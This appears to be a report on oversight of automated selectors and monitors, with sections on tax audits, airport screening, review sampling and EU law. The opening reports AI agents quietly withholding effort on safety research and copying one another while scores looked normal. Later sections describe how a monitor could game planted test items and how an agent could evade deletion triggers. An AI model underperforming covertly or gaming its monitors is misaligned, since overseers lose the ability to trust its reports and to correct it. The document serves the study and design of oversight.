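The second failure happened in a safety research project. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, so researchers could learn to defend against it. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their data to an automated scoring system. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, describes what followed.

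One agent became uneasy because its work amounted to looking for ways around safety monitoring. It recognised the project as legitimate research, but decided to stop inventing new techniques and only improve existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same.

The researchers mainly watched scores, finished datasets and summaries, which continued to look normal. Presumably the scoring system measured how well a dataset worked, not whether the technique behind it was new, so the agents could drop half the task without losing points. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

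Any of the researchers could have read the agents' notes on what they were doing earlier, so in this case people's own choices about what to watch determined what they saw. A daily count of new techniques would have shown the change, but only if someone had thought to count them before the agents stopped producing any.

Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the agents, since a request to invent ways to corrupt AI models might make a well-behaved model hesitate. He thinks an agent that won't do part of a task should refuse openly, and that it needs to feel free to do so. He sees the episode as a failure of process more than of alignment. Anthropic is more troubled, because the agents held back effort on safety research, the reluctance spread from one to another, and people did not notice at once. Such behavior would be harder to discover if agents stopped writing their reasons in a shared file.

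In the same report, Anthropic argues that models could not severely slow its safety research without people noticing at the project level. The notebook episode partly supports this, because slow progress did lead someone to investigate. That took three days on a project where people had a fairly clear idea of how fast the work should go. The same check would be much weaker on a project where nobody knows what normal progress looks like.

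### Criticism from Congress

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the hacking incidents and got a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs Casar requested and, in Casar's view, had not fully answered most of the questions.

One of those questions was which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. This was the right thing to ask, since Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week after the second letter.

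Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether they had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that one of its teams noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it. If people at Anthropic had seen a warning and ignored it, better monitors would not be enough to fix the problem.

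Casar's broadest criticism was that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By its own account, Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, which gives little reason to doubt this. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the August risk report, which relies partly on the assumption that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

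Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, since the affected organisations it reached had not complained and the company could have kept quiet. Its September assessment met some of Casar's demands. It included the results of the experiments on Mythos 5, and Anthropic released the transcript of that incident so others could check its analysis. In July it had said that it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations affected.

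Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this problem by themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that such duties, including those in the EU's AI Act, begin when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its old transcripts therefore has an advantage over one that searches thoroughly and has to publish embarrassing results. A duty to search would remove that advantage, but regulators would have to decide how thorough a search must be.

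### What METR could see

By 9 September METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR's review of the August risk report, published on 20 October, is separate and much more limited. Anthropic engaged Jurkovic and colleagues for it before announcing broader access for independent evaluators, so they saw no transcripts.

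Anthropic let an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, read internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the risk report misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the draft candid on the whole, but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment.

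Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It would be unwise to treat the review as proof that nothing is wrong, since a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models, as the model itself noted. But its criticism about the missing incident is useful even to readers who doubt the model's neutrality, because METR can ask to see that incident's transcripts.

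## Random audits, planted test items and second reviewers

METR can ask for the transcripts of an incident it has heard about. But to find incidents that a selector discarded and nobody noticed, an overseer needs a check that doesn't depend on the selector's judgment. The US tax authority and many airports have run such checks for years.

### Tax audits drawn by chance

The US Internal Revenue Service audits roughly one individual tax return in 200. It picks nearly all of these returns because a rule, a risk score or an examiner's judgement points to a possible error. About 2% of audits come from its National Research Program, which selects returns at random, sampling some groups more heavily than others, and has examiners check them almost line by line. Between 2010 and 2014 the programme audited 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year.

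In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024, first circulated in January 2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues asked whether the IRS's ordinary audit selection treated Black and other taxpayers alike. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate how likely each filer was to be Black, for 148 million returns. They calculated the audit rates in two ways, one that tends to understate the gap and one that tends to overstate it, and found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

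The IRS knows whom it audited, so this comparison didn't require random audits, but they helped to explain the gap. One possible explanation is that Black taxpayers had made larger errors. Ordinary audits can't settle that, because they measure errors only on the returns the IRS chose to audit (the selective labels problem).

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Software picked about three quarters of the audited claimants, and race was not among its inputs. Elzayn and colleagues took the randomly audited claimants, whose true errors they knew, and tried out other selectors on them. Each selector audited 1.45% of claimants, the same share as the IRS:

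| What the selector ranks by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

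(The last two are impossible in practice, because nobody knows the actual errors before the audit.)

The main cause seems to be that the IRS set its software to prioritise wrongly claimed credits over unpaid tax in general. These credits depend heavily on children, and Black claimants more often claimed a child the rules did not let them claim. One likely reason is that an unmarried partner can't claim the other partner's child, even when helping to support that child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for a credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

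The IRS's usual measure would not have exposed the problem. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS judges this software mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct. In the simulation, about 11% of the returns picked for predicted overclaiming had no underpayment, compared with 10% of those picked for predicted total underpayment. By this measure the two selectors look nearly equal, although one finds 70% more money per audit.

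Changing the target would raise the average cost of an audit from roughly $33 to $345, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The increase is small compared with the extra $4,200 the average audit would find, but the IRS would need more experienced examiners and might have to audit fewer claimants at first.

In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the general finding, which its own research had confirmed. It promised far fewer audits focused on credits, changed how its risk scores use data on where children live, and began testing two other selection methods. TACRE's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), from a Treasury advisory committee, adds that the IRS had traced part of the bias to outdated models and to parentage records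 that were missing more often for Black taxpayers. The advisory committee could not tell whether the fixes would work.

In May 2025 the IRS still had no results from its changes, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The IRS told the inspector general it would monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, but it has since had less money and fewer people to do so. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) notes that Congress has cancelled or blocked more than half of the roughly $79 billion it gave the IRS in 2022. CFO Brew reports that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. A smaller programme audits fewer Black claimants, but that alone doesn't narrow the ratio.

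Examiners miss things in random audits too. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS adjusts its results for errors that examiners overlooked, which raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, examiners find only about half of the underreported tax, even when they check returns nearly line by line. Elzayn and colleagues think such misses are concentrated among high-income people and so matter less for their comparison.

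### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where the software did this to 2.9% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it planted the item. Planting items makes targets less rare, which should help screeners find them. It also lets the airport measure recall, since it knows how many items were planted.

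Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images and 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to smuggle a real prohibited item past the screeners. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, provided each has seen about 100 planted images or more. As estimates of recall they are too high. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, but around 90% of the planted ones in the later years. (The study didn't include screeners who saw no planted images, so it can't show how much planting improves detection of real weapons.)

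One possible reason for the difference is that the planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 such images. In about one in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found those weapons more easily. But they estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

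Bags with little clutter made a much larger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images of these bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that wants a realistic score should plant more of its test weapons in cluttered bags.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the planted images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the data can't separate familiarity with the images from better skills. An average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, or about 2,760 in four years. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showed each weapon from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At that minimum rate, an average screener would have seen a typical weapon about four times. Some airports also reward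 or penalise screeners for these scores, which gives them a reason to learn the images.

An AI monitor that selects transcripts for review could learn to recognize planted test items. Suppose a company plants 50 harmful transcripts among its agents' ordinary ones, and 40 reach the reviewer. The monitor's recall is then about 80% (95% confidence interval 66–90%), but this estimate applies only to transcripts like the planted ones. If another AI model wrote all 50, they may share a style that the monitor has learned to flag. In the worst case, a monitor with a stake in the outcome could send every test item to the reviewer, withhold the real problems and still get a perfect score.

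To check whether the monitor could recognize planted transcripts, the company can mix them with real past incidents and ask a separate model to tell them apart. If that model succeeds, the monitor may be able to do it too. Real incidents with the details changed would make better test items. The company would keep these out of the monitor's training data and retire each one after a few uses, so a company with few known incidents will soon run out.

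Covert tests remain useful even when the planted images are good. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it planted nothing. Reviewers of AI transcripts could develop the same habit if every alarming transcript they had seen had been planted.

### Two reviewers and what neither found

When two reviewers check the same material, the overlap between the problems they find helps estimate how many both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

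Suppose one reviewer finds 40 problems in a set of transcripts and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems. If the second reviewer's 30 are also half of all the problems, there are about 60 in total. In general, the estimate is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different problems, so both missed about ten. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

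The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a problem the first one missed as one the first one found. That fails if some problems are harder for everyone. In this example, each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious problems and 20% of the obscure ones, and they work independently:

| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
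| Found by the second reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 50 | 50 | 74 |

The estimate from the totals is 26 too low, while separate estimates for each kind are exactly right. Sorting the problems by difficulty first therefore helps, if anyone can tell the easy ones from the hard ones. Sorting doesn't help with problems that neither reviewer can see at all, because the table would look the same even if there were 1,000 of them.

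The breast screening trial in Córdoba shows how large the error can be. Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, including 174 that both found. The formula gives a total of 259 cancers, and the two methods together found 252, so they would have missed only about seven. But at the rate in the Swedish trial's AI group, about 49 of Córdoba's 31,301 women would develop an interval cancer within two years. The number missed may be lower than 49, because two methods checked every woman and some interval cancers don't exist yet at the time of screening. Even so, seven looks much too low, because both methods relied on radiologists looking at the same images and would miss any tumour the images didn't show.

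Two leading AI models often make the same mistakes, so as reviewers they would probably miss many of the same problems. This would tend to make a capture-recapture estimate from their overlap too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. But the estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of problem and so have few finds in common.

### When the sample comes back empty

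Random sampling can catch problems that two reviewers would both miss, as long as the person reading the sample can recognise them. It works badly when problems are very rare. In this report's opening example, Selector B left 140 harmful transcripts among the 999,000 that nobody read. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain no harmful transcripts 87% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 3,000 in the unread set. Selector A left 20, and a sample of the same size would contain none of them 98% of the time, so the test would seldom show which selector was better.

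If the sample contained one harmful transcript, the company would estimate 999 in the remainder, seven times the actual number. The reviewer would have to read about 71,000 transcripts to expect to find even ten harmful ones, which would take six years at 1,000 a month.

A better plan is to sample more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose that 9,000 of the unread transcripts involve payroll, passwords or deleted files, and that these include 90 of the 140 harmful ones. The reviewer reads a random 800 of the 9,000, and 200 of the other 990,000. The 800 should contain about eight harmful transcripts. Each transcript in the group of 9,000 had an 800 in 9,000 chance of being selected, so each harmful one the reviewer finds represents 11.25 harmful transcripts in that group, and eight represent 90.

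Allowing for chance, that group contains between about 40 and 180 harmful transcripts. Selector B found 60, so even at the low figure its recall is at most about 60%. The company has learned that its selector is poor by using the same 1,000 readings that would otherwise probably have turned up nothing. It learns very little from the 200 readings in the large group, but without them nobody would ever check that group.

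The sampling weights must not come from the selector being tested. Selector B missed those 140 transcripts because it gave them low scores. If its scores also determine the sample, the reviewer will mostly read transcripts that scored just below the cutoff for the queue, as in a bank's below-the-line testing. A harmful transcript that Selector B scored very low might have a one-in-100,000 chance of being sampled. The resulting estimate is still correct on average over a huge number of samples, but nearly every individual sample will make the selector look better than it is.

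Sampling weights can instead come from facts that software records without the selector's involvement, such as which files an agent opened, or from a different kind of model. The weights should be set before the test, and every transcript should have a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

GAO reports that the IRS is testing AI models to choose the returns for its research audits, so that those audits find more errors. This could make good use of scarce examiners. But a model trained mainly on ordinary audits would steer the research audits away from whatever ordinary audits overlook, making them less useful for finding those gaps. By August 2025 the IRS had documented how the models work and how it set their risk levels, but it had put its plans for a validation process on hold, citing other priorities.

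### Rules that need no statistics

Some protections work even if nobody calculates a recall rate. The first is a log that the selector can't edit. Separate software records every item that arrived, the score it got and whether it reached a person. An investigator can later tell whether the selector rejected an item or never received it. Storage is cheap, because a million transcripts of 500,000 tokens each take up only about two terabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log keeps everything that customers and employees typed, and a thief could get all of it by stealing one archive.

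An overseer can also set triggers that the selector doesn't control, such as a rule that any run deleting more than 100 records goes to a person, whatever the monitor's score. A rule like this would have brought Mythos Preview's deletion of cluster jobs to a researcher, even though Anthropic's second stage discarded the monitor's flags. Such triggers also cause false alarms. If one run in 2,000 sets off a trigger, the triggers alone will fill half of the reviewer's 1,000 places. Managers will want to loosen them, as TD Bank's did, so someone outside the team that handles the alerts should have to approve any change. An agent that knows the limit can also avoid the trigger by deleting 99 records at a time.

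The reviewer needs a way to open and search the raw records without going through the selector. Someone who knows what to look for can find more this way than with a random sample, as in the lawsuit over neck fans. The company has to pay for a search tool and control who uses it, since the same access would let a curious employee read customers' conversations. A reviewer who spends a tenth of the month searching also reads 100 fewer transcripts from Selector B's queue, about six of them harmful. That seems worthwhile for a chance to find some of the 140 harmful transcripts that the selector missed.

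Finally, people who are harmed or see something wrong should be able to complain to a person without the selector filtering the complaint. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission. Someone has to read the complaints, most of which may be trivial or mistaken, and protect employees who report their own team. People can also complain only about what they notice. A Black taxpayer could dispute an audit, but could not tell from a single letter that the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers about three times as often.

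## European law on decisions prepared by machines

People rejected by software often can't find out how it assessed them, which makes it hard to complain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on whether this restriction also covers a company that prepares a decision and leaves the last step to someone else.

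### A score from one company, a refusal from another

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the estimate, called a score, to banks and other businesses. *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023, concerns a woman, named only as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

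The lender could see the score but not how SCHUFA had arrived at it, so OQ couldn't get a full explanation from either company. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She took the matter to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must normally be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result.

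If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. The Court rejected that argument in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning. The GDPR's preamble says that it may include "a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The calculation of a score can therefore be a decision.
2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
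3. The score seriously affected the person, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court added that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because Article 22 would not cover a score calculated by one company if another made the final decision. The person would also lose the right to an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally couldn't. The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

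The EU Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German rule covered the use of scores but not their creation.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court set no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The parties in another case may have to argue over the evidence.

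A high rate of refusals after a low score doesn't quite prove that the score caused them. The clerks' memos at the US Supreme Court raise the same problem, because the justices refuse nearly all petitions anyway. Comparing similar applicants with different scores, or checking what the bank does when a score is missing, would be more informative. The inference is safer for ordinary loans, since banks presumably don't refuse almost everyone.

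The test has one great advantage for anyone worried about AI systems selecting what their overseers see. Its result depends on what happens to people after the machine has done its part, so a human signature at the end does not decide it alone.

### Since the judgment

The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar question, as the Court of Justice of the EU notes in its press release. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. A company that sells software for scoring job applicants may therefore be responsible, along with the employer that uses it.

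In February 2025 the Court addressed the trade-secret argument that SCHUFA had relied on. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in the check. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

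The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, described the changes as a move away from the general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop them. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks on a final text come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 stays as it is until those talks finish.

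### Dropping an application, or putting it last

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications and has one recruiter. Software could help in several ways:

| What happens | Does a person read a low-scoring application? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects 1,900 and passes on 100 | No | Yes, though an exception may allow it |
| The software ranks all 2,000, and the recruiter reads the top 150 | In practice, no | Probably, by the reasoning in SCHUFA |
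| The software ranks all 2,000, and the recruiter reads every one | Yes | Perhaps, if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking |

The SCHUFA judgment is hardly needed for the case in the first row, because the GDPR's preamble already mentions online recruiting "without any human intervention", which is what happened to the 1,900 applicants the software rejected. How carefully the recruiter reads the other 100 makes no difference to them. The employer may still be allowed to do this, since European data protection authorities accepted in guidelines from 2018 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. But rejected applicants would then have the right to ask for a human to look at their case.

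Ranking is a harder case because nobody refuses applicant number 1,600. The employer can argue that the recruiter was free to read on, and that a place in a queue depends on the other applicants and on how fast the recruiter reads, whereas SCHUFA's score was a judgement about one person. But an employer with one recruiter knows beforehand that low-ranked applications will go unread. For applicant 1,600 the result is the same as a rejection, and the Court's worry about splitting a decision to avoid the rule applies here too. This extends the Court's reasoning, since the Court did not have to rule on a queue.

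Having the recruiter glance at all 2,000 applications would not be enough, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the software and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

Article 22 might also apply to breast screening. If a programme let AI clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist reading them, as the AI strategy tested in Córdoba would have done, each woman cleared this way would arguably be subject to an automated decision. The GDPR is stricter when such decisions use health data, and requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

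Most of the other selectors in this report fall outside Article 22, which was written to protect people from being judged by a machine alone, not to protect overseers from misleading selections. A money launderer whom the bank's software overlooks has no wish to complain, and the launderer's victims can't invoke the article because the software made no decision about them. When a monitor discards an AI agent's transcript, the decision may not concern any person.

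### When the selector itself is high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with oversight more directly. It puts duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

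The employment entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that filters job applications, so a system that selects what human decision-makers see can itself be high-risk. Some listed systems are exempt if they only do a preparatory task, but the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, such as software that scores applicants on their personal qualities. Annex III has no entry for software that looks for money laundering, moderates posts or monitors a company's own AI agents.

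Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor how it operates, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

The recruiter's power to override covers rejections as well as recommendations, since the Act counts decisions among a system's outputs. But the recruiter can't sensibly reverse a rejection without knowing about it, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require the system to show rejected applications. The duty to monitor for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" comes closest to requiring this, because a recruiter could hardly notice that a filter rejects good applicants without looking at some of those it rejected.

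The warning about automation bias helps even less with selection. A recruiter who heeds it will read the 100 shortlisted applications more sceptically, but still won't see the other 1,900. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues more broadly that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter has to review in a morning.

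Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Even so, an employer would have a weak argument for logging only the shortlist, because wrongful rejection is one of the main risks of a hiring system and a log without rejections can't reveal it.

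The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Their logs must include the input data "for which the search has led to a match". Article 14 also requires that two people normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the system scans 10,000 faces and reports 12 matches, people will check those 12 and the log will preserve them. These minimum requirements would not reveal a wanted person among the other 9,988. Keeping all the faces would be worse than missing that match, because it would create an archive of thousands of innocent passers-by. But checking only the reported matches causes verification bias, and tests with volunteers whose faces are on the list would be a better way to measure the misses.

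The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Some incidents have gone unnoticed for longer than that minimum, including Anthropic's fourth hacking incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

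Deployers of systems listed in Annex III must also tell people if the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This duty is broader than Article 22 because it covers ranking systems even when a human makes the final choice. An applicant who knows that software ranked the applications can at least ask about the ranking.

### Not before December 2027

None of these three articles applies yet. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets new dates:

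| High-risk system | Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes |

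A private employer that installs a hiring filter in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply. Providers update AI products often, so this exemption may not last long, but people will disagree about which updates count as significant.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26, but it weakened a separate duty to make sure that staff understand AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the amendments, shows that companies must now support their staff's AI literacy without having to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

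### A competent human with a short list

These laws cover the human reviewer in some detail but barely address what the reviewer gets to see. An experienced recruiter with full authority and an hour for each of the 100 applications the filter let through still couldn't rescue a strong applicant it had dropped. The World Economic Forum's article adds that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they have the skill to tell when they should.

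Many companies may do even less. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

The best reply is that the duties work together. If the log includes the rejected applications, a competent overseer will know to look at some of them. Suppose the recruiter reads 200 of the 1,900 at random, without seeing their scores, and finds six people worth interviewing. That suggests there are about 57 among all 1,900, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 120. The employer would then have good reason to change the filter. The duty to monitor the system gives the employer a reason to run this test.

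This is a fair reading of the Act, but a company can read it more narrowly, and much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the employer has a trained recruiter and a log. An experiment could plant 20 strong applications among the 2,000 and count how many reach the recruiter.

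Regulators will have some power to inspect AI systems directly. The Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to certain AI systems and to keep the relevant data, much as the Commission can demand data from large platforms under the Digital Services Act. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities would usually oversee a hiring filter from a small vendor.

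The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Articles 12, 14 and 26. These would be a convenient place to say that a system that filters people must log everyone it rejects, and that the overseer must regularly read a random sample of the rejected cases. The employer in this example would need ten hours to read 200 applications at three minutes each.
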